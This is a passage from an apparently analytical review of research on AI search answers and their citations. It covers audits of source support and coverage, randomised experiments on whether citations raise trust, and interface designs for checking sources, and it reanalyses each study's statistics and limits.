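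Xu and colleagues compared the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary search results, using ratings of website credibility from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73, which was higher than the 0.61 average for the whole first page of results but slightly lower than the score for the top three. Nearly 30 per cent of the cited sites were not on the first page. The credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of whether its claims were supported.

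A citation also doesn't show how much of the source the answer uses. Huang and colleagues divided summaries into individual facts and used a language model to estimate how far each cited source supported them. They call this "coverage", but they measure it only against the cited sources, whereas coverage as defined above uses a list of needed facts. In Google's overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average of the sources cited with them, pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below, and Wikipedia scored 5 points above. A reader who sees a Reddit thread among the links may think the summary reflects users' experience even when little of it comes from that thread.

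Short pages seemed to contribute much less than long ones, but this finding depends heavily on the method. The researchers had scored each page by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages that might match. When they averaged over all passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. They also stress that their scores cannot show whether a source deserved more space. For example, a forum thread may have contributed little because it repeated Wikipedia or because it was wrong.

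Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40 per cent rarer when GPT searched the web than when it answered from memory, and 60 per cent rarer in Google's overviews. Words that express certainty declined less. Some of the drop in tentative words may be appropriate, because a system that has found a source has less reason to hedge. It would be misleading where the source itself was tentative, but the study did not compare the answers with their sources sentence by sentence.

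### Scoring a report against a list of needed facts

Unlike these methods, rubric scoring starts from a list of the points a good answer needs, so it can measure the fraction that a report covers. An assessor writes the list, and a person or a model then looks for each point in the report. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has long used a version called nugget scoring, in which a nugget is a single fact. Assessors mark some nuggets as vital and others as acceptable, so that a system gains little by collecting trivia.

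TREC applied the idea to cited reports in its 2024 NeuCLIR track and its 2025 RAGTIME track. Systems receive a description of what the reader wants to know and write a report of limited length from a fixed collection of news articles, most of them not in English. Assessors score both the nuggets and the support for each sentence. The fixed collection helps greatly in studying omissions, because assessors can establish that a missing fact was available to the system. They can rarely be sure of that on the open web. However, the task leaves out many problems that arise in practice, such as content farms, pages that a search engine cannot show and material that changes from day to day.

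A report's coverage score depends on who lists the needed facts and how they weigh them. A report that contains six of fifteen needed facts has a coverage of 0.40. If the assessor marks five of the fifteen as vital and the report contains four of those, its coverage of vital facts is 0.80. If a second assessor adds five facts to the list, all missing from the report, the same report's overall coverage drops to 6/20, or 0.30.

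Weighting matters even more for the blood-pressure supplement. A rubric with one point for each of the four trials would give the report a respectable 0.75, even though its answer is badly wrong. Weighting the trials by number of participants would give it 150/1,350, or 0.11, because the missing trial had 1,200 of the 1,350 participants. To choose the second rubric, the assessor has to know about the large trial and understand why it matters, which depends more on expertise in the subject than on careful scoring.

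Assessors can also miss what the systems miss. Because nobody can read everything, assessors often build the list partly from documents that the competing systems retrieved. If none of the systems found the large trial, the list may omit it too, and a report without it could score 1.00. An independent expert might notice the gap but would also have preferences about what to include. For the question "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which the EBU and BBC study used, a constitutional lawyer might want court rulings, while a political scientist might want election results. Neither list is simply correct, and a short answer cannot cover both.

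Rubrics matter more when they are also used in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a way to train research agents with rubrics as the source of reward. This rewards an agent for including what the rubric's author thought of, but not for finding anything else. The paper also judges citations by a looser rule than Liu and colleagues did. It counts a cited passage as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement, whereas Liu and colleagues gave credit for partial support only when the citations together supported the whole sentence. The same report could have a much higher precision score under the looser rule.

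### How much trust the scores justify

The right level of trust depends on how many claims a reader needs. In AI Overviews for trending queries, an average of about 11 per cent of claims are not supported by the pages they cite, so a reader who relies on a single claim runs about that risk. If a decision depends on five claims, the chance that at least one lacks support is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44 per cent. This assumes that unsupported claims occur independently. In practice some overviews contain many and others none, which would lower the figure. The risk that a claim is false could be higher or lower than the risk that it lacks support, because an unsupported claim may be true and a supported one may be false.

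How much readers should trust AI reports also depends on how good the alternatives are, and few audits test any. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when it was Russia that had shelled it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. For loaded questions like these, a reader who switched from a chatbot to a search engine could end up worse off, even though chatbots make many mistakes. Thirty questions are too few to show whether the same is true for other topics.

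Audits measure outputs, not what readers notice. Xu and colleagues say they did not study whether errors in overviews affect what people believe, and Huang and colleagues make no claim about whether users would notice the differences they found. An unsupported claim does no harm if readers skip it or check it, but a single omission can do a great deal of harm if everyone acts on the answer. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study, who were checking answers as part of their job and already knew the story, reported that checking one answer thoroughly could take several hours.

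## Randomised experiments on whether citations raise trust

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees citations. The groups are then alike on average, so if their trust ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the citations are the likely cause. Comparing users of a tool that cites its sources with users of one that doesn't would reveal little about the effect of citations, because more careful or more trusting people may prefer one of the tools.

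The two main randomised experiments on citations and trust both began in March 2024. Ding and colleagues tested their ideas about anti-monitoring and social proof. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment about sixteen times as large, which compared citations with other features of AI search. Both experiments asked people for ratings, so they measured trust rather than reliance.

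### Two designs

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, and GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. The answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Citations appeared as small numerals that revealed a web address when hovered over. Participants then rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

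GPT-4 generated each answer without consulting sources. The website then searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the top results as citations. A "valid" citation was therefore a page that ranked high in that search, whether or not it supported every sentence. In the random condition, the citations linked to pages from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about tax. Random and valid citations looked the same until a participant hovered over them.

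Li and Aral recruited 4,927 American adults, also through Prolific, and matched them to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read answers to the same nine queries, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews, and every group saw the same wording. One group saw the plain AI text. Each of four other groups saw it with one addition: reference links, coloured highlighting, an explanation of how the system works, or the percentage of users who had supposedly found it helpful. The sixth group saw the text in the format of an ordinary Google search snippet and was told that AI had not created it.

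Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. They also asked participants whether they would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

Participants in the smaller experiment chose their own questions, which gave them some reason to care about the answers, but they all read different texts. Li and Aral kept the text constant, which meant asking people to judge answers to questions they might never have asked.

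### How much citations add

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, answers had an average rating of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The gain from having any citations was statistically significant, but, contrary to their prediction, the difference between one and five was not. They suggest that a single well-chosen citation may be enough to reassure people. Another possible explanation is that people see five numerals in a row after a three-sentence answer as one signal.

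Li and Aral found a smaller gain. The table shows how each feature changed the ratings compared with the plain AI text.

| Feature | Trust | Willingness to share | p-value for trust, reassigning participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 | 0.030 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 | below 0.01 |
| Explanation | −0.011 | +0.011 | 0.766 |
| Feedback from users | +0.018 | +0.022 | 0.640 |
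| Ordinary search format | +0.043 | +0.141 | 0.272 |

Both gains from citations are small. Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. This is about 0.16 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. The gain in Li and Aral's experiment was about 0.07 of a standard deviation.

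The estimates are also less certain than the main analyses suggest. Both teams counted every rating as a separate piece of evidence, although each person gave nine or ten. Someone who rates generously tends to do so throughout, so ten ratings from one person are worth less than one rating from each of ten people. To allow for this, the standard error (the likely size of the chance error in an estimate) should grow by a factor of

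√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person.

Li and Aral dealt with this problem by shuffling the assignment to groups 500 times and counting how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. This happened 3 per cent of the time for references, so that gain is probably real, and 27 per cent of the time for the difference between AI and ordinary search. These results imply standard errors about twice as large as the published ones, which corresponds to a ρ of a little under 0.4. If Ding and colleagues' participants were equally consistent, the gain of 0.394 in that study would have a standard error of about 0.19 and would only just pass the usual test for significance.

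The effect also varied by topic. References significantly raised trust for three of Li and Aral's nine queries: those on jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police and government policy to fight inflation. The inflation answer wrongly recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about how governments fight deflation. References therefore raised trust in a wrong answer, even though readers could have found the mistake by reading the cited article.

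References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and more among Democrats than Republicans. The gain did not depend significantly on how often people used generative AI, which is some reason to expect a similar effect now that far more people are used to these tools than in 2024.

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) found that citations made no significant difference to how people rated chatbot answers. Its analysis covers 66 self-described liberals and conservatives, who rated screenshots of answers on divisive subjects such as abortion, gun laws and immigration. Half of the answers had three citations. Political agreement mattered much more than citations. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the chatbot's performance about 0.55 points higher when an answer fitted their politics than when it challenged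 them.

Citations may do little for readers who already hold a firm view. Li and Aral's results partly fit this explanation, because references produced no significant gain in trust for gun control, immigration, healthcare or climate change. But oversight of the police is also divisive, and references did raise trust there. The smaller study is weak evidence in any case. It had 198 ratings each for cited and uncited answers, so it could easily have missed a gain of 0.09. The chatbot also wrote the cited and uncited answers separately, so their wording differed as well as their citations.

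### Random and broken citations

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues write that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Yet they report in their results that random citations lowered trust. Both statements draw on a regression that compares valid citations with none, and random citations with valid ones:

valid − none = +0.394

random − valid = −0.268

random − none = 0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126

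Answers with random citations scored only about an eighth of a point higher than answers with none. The published errors and group sizes suggest a standard error of about 0.09 for this difference, even before adjusting for repeated ratings, so it could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also found no significant difference between answers with random citations that participants had checked, which averaged 7.55, and answers without citations, which averaged 7.73 (p = 0.38). Their experiment therefore does not establish whether random citations raise trust.

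It is also unclear why answers with random citations were rated lower than those with valid ones. Participants could tell the citations apart only by hovering over them, which they did for only about 10 per cent of cited answers. Checking would have to lower the ratings of checked answers by about 2.7 points to explain the whole gap of 0.268. But checked answers with random citations scored only 0.6 or 0.7 points below the average for valid citations, which would explain a gap of less than 0.1.

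People who found one irrelevant page may also have marked down later answers. Ding and colleagues compared ratings of the three questions before a check with ratings of the three after it, and found no significant change. The gap may also reflect chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. The gap is no longer significant if its standard error is twice the published figure.

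Li and Aral tested whether invalid citations reduce trust by comparing each person's ratings of answers with and without them. They used seven of the nine queries, because Google's own references for inflation and vaccines were already faulty. For each participant in the reference group, three of the seven answers contained one bad link among the good ones. The bad link was broken or led to an irrelevant page, depending on the query. Trust ratings differed by −0.021 points when an answer contained a bad link, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.01. Any average reduction in trust was therefore very small.

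Differences in design may explain why the two experiments' results seem to conflict. Ding and colleagues replaced every citation in an answer, so anyone who checked would find an irrelevant address. Li and Aral replaced a single link, which few readers probably opened, because references led to only about one more click for every three answers than plain text did.

If each extra click opened one of four links at random, readers would have found the bad link in about 8 per cent of the answers that contained one (1/3 × 1/4). Even if every reader who found it had lowered their rating by half a point, average trust would have fallen by only 0.04, which is within Li and Aral's margin of error. Their result therefore doesn't show whether readers missed the bad link or noticed it and didn't care.

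Li and Aral looked for signs that people noticed bad links in the first answer they read, since they spent the most time on it and clicked most. A bad link there did not significantly affect trust either, but with only one rating per person, the margin of error was about 0.17 points either way. A better test would show some randomly chosen readers that a citation is bad before they give their rating.

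### Checking and distrust

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.77 per cent. A check meant hovering over a citation number, which showed the cited page's address but not its contents. The share of answers that participants compared with a cited page must therefore be lower, and could be much lower. Participants did not check more or less often as they went through the ten questions.

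Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. They included 59 of the 101 people shown five citations but only 24 of the 96 shown one. More links may make people more curious about the sources. But a mouse is also more likely to pass over one of five numerals by chance, so some of the recorded checks may have been accidents.

People who checked an answer tended to trust it less, as the anti-monitoring theory predicts. However, the researchers did not randomise checking, and participants rated each answer after they had the chance to check it, so the doubt may have come before or after the check. A difficult question could also have caused both the doubt and the check. Ratings of later answers did not fall after a check, which suggests that a bad address did little damage to trust in the chatbot as a whole, but this cannot show why participants gave the checked answer a low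 rating.

Li and Aral report that people who trusted an AI answer more clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on the page, which looks like the opposite pattern. This reveals little about whether trusting readers check sources, because the count covers every click on the page, including those for the six ratings, and most people who saw AI answers had no source links to click.

### Highlighting, explanations and labels

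Uncertainty highlighting uses colour to show how confident a system is in different parts of an answer. Li and Aral coloured statements by hand, using green for those with valid references and orange for those where they had found conflicting evidence online. Participants read that green meant Google Search had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. So the colours reflected outside support for a statement more than the model's own confidence.

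Some highlighted answers had both colours and others had only orange. Overall, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points. Li and Aral conclude that it does so even when an answer also shows which statements have strong support, but their figures give this little backing. Answers with only orange scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours. If s is the share of highlighted answers that had only orange, the effect of using both colours can be worked out as follows:

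both colours − plain text = −0.157 + 0.338 × s

Showing both colours probably changed trust very little. The estimated change is +0.01 if half of the answers showed only orange warnings, and −0.04 if a third did. Nearly all of the fall seems to come from the answers with only warnings, which scored between 0.33 and 0.38 points below the plain text.

A fall in trust can be an improvement, since Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence about the orange passages. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) also measured decisions, and found that colour-coded highlighting helped people detect a search tool's errors and decide more accurately. Higher trust in cited answers need not mean worse decisions either. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which citations were associated with less overreliance.

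The explanation of Google's system in Li and Aral's experiment had no effect on trust on average. The strengths it mentioned, such as the use of high-quality web results, may have offset the weaknesses, such as bias and misread facts. It did raise trust among people who had never used generative AI. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how 508 people judged its information about sunscreen, and that people's existing attitudes mattered more.

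The feedback from users also had almost no effect on average, but its effect depended on whether the percentage shown was high or low. The percentages were random, between 65 and 95 for some answers and between 5 and 35 for others. Answers with low percentages scored 0.213 points below answers with high ones. By the same arithmetic as for the colours, high percentages raised trust by roughly 0.09 to 0.12 points compared with the plain text, about as much as references did. The percentages are a more direct form of social proof than citations because they were presented as other users' opinions.

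Li and Aral write that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the trust score was only 0.043 points higher for the traditional format, and that difference did not hold up in their reshuffling check. The difference in willingness to share did (p = 0.024). The AI label alone may not explain even that result, because the groups also saw different page formats. Participants in the traditional group also read a single finished answer, not a list of results to compare. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of 47 studies of journalism, likewise reports no consistent penalty for AI authorship. Of the 28 studies with usable results on credibility, most found no effect or one that depended on conditions such as the topic.

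### What the trust score can hide

References raised Li and Aral's trust score, an average of five ratings, by 0.091 points. That could mean a rise of 0.091 on every rating, or a rise of 0.455 on accuracy and none on the other four. The score therefore cannot show whether citations make a report seem more complete or less biased, which are the impressions most likely to stop a reader from looking for omissions.

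Li and Aral defend averaging the five ratings by showing that they tend to move together. Their supplement gives a factor loading for each rating, which measures how closely it follows the common pattern. Squaring the loading gives the share of the rating's variation that the pattern explains. Depending on the query, this share is 83 to 90 per cent for accuracy, 46 to 60 per cent for completeness, and only 17 to 32 per cent for lack of bias. Most of the variation in perceived bias was therefore separate from what the other ratings had in common, and the average could rise without any change in perceived bias.

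Li and Aral's supplement reports the effect of references on the average of the items and on willingness to share, but not on each item. Ding and colleagues used a single rating, which can't separate impressions such as completeness and bias. Reanalysing Li and Aral's existing ratings could show whether references changed either one.

### Votes between competing answers

Other evidence comes from websites where people compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. These sites don't assign citations at random, so the votes can show what preferred answers have in common but not what caused the preference. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who asked their own questions. Answers that cited more sources won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model judge whether the cited pages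 supported the claims.

They estimated a coefficient β for each feature of an answer. If two answers are otherwise equal, and one has a standard deviation more of the feature, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, which correspond to chances of winning of 57.1 and 56.8 per cent. Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones. The irrelevant citations may not have caused this, because longer answers also won more often, and an answer that covers more material may contain more citations of both kinds.

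Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 votes by 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions. With other features held constant, increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while more diverse citations raised it by 1.8 points.

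This contradicts the public votes less than it seems to. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different pages score 2, but if three of the four go to the same page, the score is 0.81. Adding citations without adding diversity largely means citing the same pages again. Miroyan and colleagues counted sources, and researchers may welcome additional sources even if they dislike that repetition.

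For a second set of 169 votes, cast by annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them, Hou and colleagues also counted mismatches, such as a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. Readers can spot this kind of fault without opening a source, but they had to click on Li and Aral's broken links to discover that they were broken.

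## Experiments with source layouts, marked passages and highlighted snapshots

To check a statement against a numbered link, a reader has to open the page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the statement. Some designs shorten this process. A visible source list shows each page's title and an excerpt near the answer. A retrieved passage saves the reader from searching the page, and a link from a phrase to its passage also shows which words to compare. A highlighted snapshot marks the passage on an image of the original page. Each design lowers c, the time a check takes in the cost model, so people should check more often and catch more errors.

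Bare links could be much improved, since users seldom check them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chat systems in which ChatGPT had the highest rates of checking, at about 22 per cent for hovering over references and 12 per cent for clicking on them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants overrelied less on answers that listed sources, even though they clicked on any of the sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The reputation of the linked sites may have helped more than the content of the pages. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites findings that people engage more with sources when the answer itself contains the evidence, for example under a dropdown button, but adds that the best design is still unclear.

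### Where the sources appear

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested source layouts with 394 people in the United States. Each participant questioned a chatbot at least four times about a disputed policy, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay on it. The chatbot searched the web before answering. One randomly chosen group saw no sources. The other groups saw the same titles, site names and excerpts in one of four layouts:

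- a collapsible list that opened at the click of a button
- a card that appeared when the mouse hovered over a citation
- a footer list below each answer
- a sidebar that kept each source level with its citation

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared the four layouts again with 372 new participants. This time everyone watched a video on checking sources and had to cite at least four sources. The table gives averages per person for the whole session.

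| Layout | Hovers over source details, 2025 | Hovers over source details, 2026 | Times a source was opened, 2026 | Seconds spent reading sources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer list | 26.7 | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 24.0 | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

People hovered far more when the source details were always in view. The extra hovering is weak evidence that they checked the sources, because a mouse often crosses a sidebar on its way to something else. In the footer and sidebar layouts, hovering also reveals nothing new, because the title and excerpt are already visible.

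Opening a source is a better sign of checking, and people did this most with the collapsible list and least with the hover card. Clicks in the 2025 experiment followed the same order, with 0.85 per person for the collapsible list and 0.32 for the hover card. People seem to read the excerpt instead of visiting the page. In 2026, people with hover cards put an average of 5.4 citations in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times, so many of them must have cited pages they had seen only as an excerpt. Reading times varied enormously within each group, which suggests that a few careful readers account for much of the total.

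The layouts made little difference to trust. The 2026 experiment found no significant effect on perceived transparency, trust or confidence. In the 2025 experiment, they had few effects on how people rated the chatbot. The sidebar did appear to change people's opinions, as those who saw it moved further towards agreeing with the policy than those who saw no sources.

That result depends on how many citations a person saw. In He and Liu's statistical model, the estimated effect of the sidebar on agreement is

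1.89 − 0.06 × number of citations

on a logarithmic scale. If they entered the raw number of citations, 1.89 is the effect for someone who saw none, and it multiplies the odds of a more favourable shift by e^1.89, or about 6.6. In the 2026 experiment, which used the same chatbot model, participants saw about 26 citations each. At that number the estimate falls to 0.33, which multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The researchers conclude that the sidebar persuades people without needing many citations, because the −0.06 was not statistically significant. Their best estimates nevertheless leave little persuasion at the number of citations people probably saw. The model also adjusts for hovering and clicking, which the layout itself influenced, and this makes its estimates harder to interpret.

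The same arithmetic also weakens their finding that visible sources reduced how much people felt they had learned. The estimated loss disappears at about 26 citations for the footer and 24 for the sidebar.

*Seeing to Think?* also reports that as the number of citations rose, people with a sidebar scored better at combining sources in their essays, relative to people with a collapsible list. Sidebar users looked at a source immediately after 52 per cent of their writing actions, compared with 32 per cent for the collapsible list. Keeping sources in view could plausibly improve essays, but these averaged only about 125 words and were scored by a language model, and the researchers did not randomise the number of citations. They estimated that the sidebar overtakes the collapsible list at about 22 citations, so a typical participant, who saw 26, would have gained little.

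### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested two ways to spare readers from having to search a long page once they open it. They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place, what it found and what its authors recommended. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had asked a model to write.

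One group of 54 people could consult the full article. The other two groups could not open it. One saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query. The other saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
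| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but this hides a large difference in the kind of mistake people made. The last two rows follow from the others if 30 per cent of every participant's answers were wrong. Writing f for the share of wrong answers that people accepted,

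accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (1 − 2f)

For the explanation group, the left side is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives an f of about 0.60. These readers accepted nearly every correct answer and most of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues' own tests confirm that this group was significantly worse at spotting errors than the other two. People who saw passages accepted the fewest wrong answers but also rejected about one in six correct answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm them.

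The explanations also raised trust in the system that produced the answers. People who had explanations rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article and 4.3 for those who had passages, although the answers came from the same set. Trust in the supporting material hardly differed.

This comparison puts the explanations at a disadvantage because of how they were produced. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, and it usually did, though it sometimes objected to a false one. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. They had reason to expect an impartial check, but they usually got an argument for the answer. An explanation that gave the case for and against might mislead fewer people.

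For simple answers, such as a place name, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants judged lists and summaries better with the full article than with the explanations. The full article also seemed to work better than the passages, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Search reports consist largely of summaries, so a few matching paragraphs may help less with a report than with a table of facts.

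Irons and colleagues excluded from their analysis any article for which a participant had hardly used the supporting material. Their results therefore describe people who look at the evidence, whereas He and Liu's participants rarely looked at much of the evidence in their study. Irons and colleagues' task also involved only errors in what the system had written. For omissions, they cite an earlier study in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than those who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information.

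### Linking a phrase to its passage

A reader given a retrieved passage still has to work out which words support which claim. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) describe an early system that makes this connection. It shows a summary beside its source, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlights the matching words in the source. GPT-4 wrote the summary, split it into small claims and then matched each claim to a passage. Because GPT-4 matched the claims after writing the summary, a link shows where support may lie, not necessarily the text the model drew on.

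The researchers recruited 21 people, whose median age was 60, to answer questions about patients' medical notes. They analysed the results of the 20 who finished. Each person answered half of the questions with the links and half without. Each question had five options, and any number could be right, so guessing would rarely succeed. Some summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, such as a statement that contradicted the note.

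When the summary contained errors, participants answered 70 per cent of questions correctly with the links and 12.5 per cent without. They were also faster with the links, taking an average of 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. When doctors had verified the summary, participants answered 90 per cent correctly with the links and 75 per cent without, but this difference was not statistically significant. The links made no significant difference to participants' confidence in their answers for either type of summary.

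The gain for faulty summaries is based on 40 answers in each condition, two from each person, to questions the researchers had designed to be tricky. Its true size is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The notes were only about 300 words long. If readers overlook contradictions in a text that short, they will probably overlook more in the dozens of pages behind a long research report.

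Experts reviewed 159 of the links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look supported. However, most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary, and in those cases the link can be useful because it takes the reader to the passage that contradicts the claim.

*Traceable Text* also has a feature that could reveal some omissions. Holding down a key highlights every part of the source that appears in the summary, so the unmarked parts are what the summary left out. A patient could see, for example, that the summary skipped a paragraph about a drug. The experiment did not measure whether people used the feature to check for omissions, and the feature works only for documents that the system has already found.

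*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inserts quotations into its answers and underlines them in green, yellow or red according to how closely they match the source document. Clicking on a quotation opens the document at that point. The colours measure agreement with the source, unlike uncertainty highlighting based on a model's own confidence. The researchers tested the system with 26 people who work in film, journalism and other creative fields.

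With the colours, hovers rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person and trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. The number of times people opened a source rose from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance. Nearly all the extra hovers were over the coloured quotations, which people could not hover over in the other version. Hovers over the ordinary citation numbers fell from a total of about 90 to 30.

Of the 84 quotations flagged yellow or red, 79 were wrong, most of them invented or credited to the wrong source. But the researchers did not review the green quotations, which made up about 94 per cent of all quotations, so the study does not show how many of those were wrong. A green line also means only that the words are in the document, and one participant complained that some of the documents were out of date.

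A more detailed display can lower trust. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 NASA researchers edited drafts written by a language model. One version of the tool let them click on a sentence to see the original text behind it. The other broke the answer and its sources into separate claims, matched them, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out. Trust in the model was lower with the detailed version, at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22, but participants kept about as much of the draft's wording with either version. The two experiments' results may differ because one display was mostly green and the other drew attention to faults. Neither change in trust came with a clear change in behaviour.

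### How a system marks a page image

The designs above show text taken out of its original page. An image of the page keeps the layout, including tables, charts and captions, and also works when the text is hard to extract. A system can mark the evidence on the image in two different ways.

*VISA* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trains a vision-language model, which can read both text and images, to mark the part of a page that supports its answer. Given a question and one or more page images, the model writes an answer, names the supporting page and gives the coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box, which the software draws on the page.

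The researchers scored each box by how well it matched the correct region:

overlap score = area that the two boxes share / area that they cover together

A box counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a quarter of its height too low scores 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, so it would pass even though it misses the first lines of the evidence.

Models found it much harder to draw a box around the evidence on a page than to answer the question. A large model without special training answered 60.4 per cent of questions about Wikipedia pages correctly but drew only 1.5 per cent of the boxes correctly. A smaller model trained for the task got 54.2 per cent of the boxes right when it saw only the correct page. With two other pages mixed in, as in a real search, this fell to 37.7 per cent. Boxes around tables, lists and images were less accurate than boxes around paragraphs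 near the top of the page. The trained model did better on single pages of medical papers, where it got 68.2 per cent of the boxes right.

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen newer models and found that even the largest still rarely scored above 35 per cent for locating the evidence unless they had been trained to do it. Training raised the scores of medium-sized models by more than 20 points. The paper also found a noticeable share of wrong boxes in the medical data from the *VISA* project, which would affect both the models trained on it and their scores.

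A single box suits a fact that appears in one place, but a claim such as "most trials found a benefit" depends on several pages and on reasoning that connects them. *Look as You Think* (2025) points out that *VISA* links only the final answer to its evidence, not the intermediate steps. *Chain of Evidence* (2026) extends the boxes to questions whose answers draw on several documents.

The other way is to write the report first and then look for its words on the page. *DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the apps on a user's phone. Language models choose the apps, enter the search terms and tap through to the results. On each useful page, the system scrolls down four times, about two-thirds of a screen each time, and joins the images into one long screenshot. Software turns the screenshots into text, and a language model writes a report from that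 text.

A program then compares points in the report with the text on the screenshots. If the similarity reaches 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the program links the point to the most similar piece of text. Tapping the citation opens the screenshot with that text marked. This prevents some errors, because the marked words appear on the screenshot and no model has to estimate their coordinates.

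However, similarly worded texts can mean very different things. One common measure of difference is the number of characters that must change to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. "Refunds are available" differs from "Refunds are not available" by 4 characters out of 25, so their similarity is 0.84. Under that measure, a report stating that refunds are available could link to a line stating that they are not. A reader who opened the screenshot would see the contradiction, but one who noticed only the citation would be misled.

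### Three studies of reports with linked screenshots

DroidRetriever's developers tested it in three studies with 51 participants in total. All were aged between 21 and 34, and few were women. The participants in the first two studies came from a local university and used their phones for more than three hours a day. Young, frequent phone users like these may find it easier than most people to move between a report and screenshots.

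In the study of report writing, 16 participants took notes and the system wrote reports from the same screenshots for 13 tasks, such as listing afternoon trains or comparing two phones. Two of the researchers listed the essential points for each task. The reports covered a larger share of these points than the notes did (p = 0.0096), with similar accuracy (p = 0.77). Participants rated the system's report above their own notes in 110 of 208 comparisons and below them in 21.

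These results are weak evidence about omissions in search, because the researchers had already chosen the relevant screens and the system only had to include what those screens showed. The comparison also favoured the system, since the participants had been asked for notes and may have recorded only what they needed. The system's accuracy score, like a citation score, did not account for missing points.

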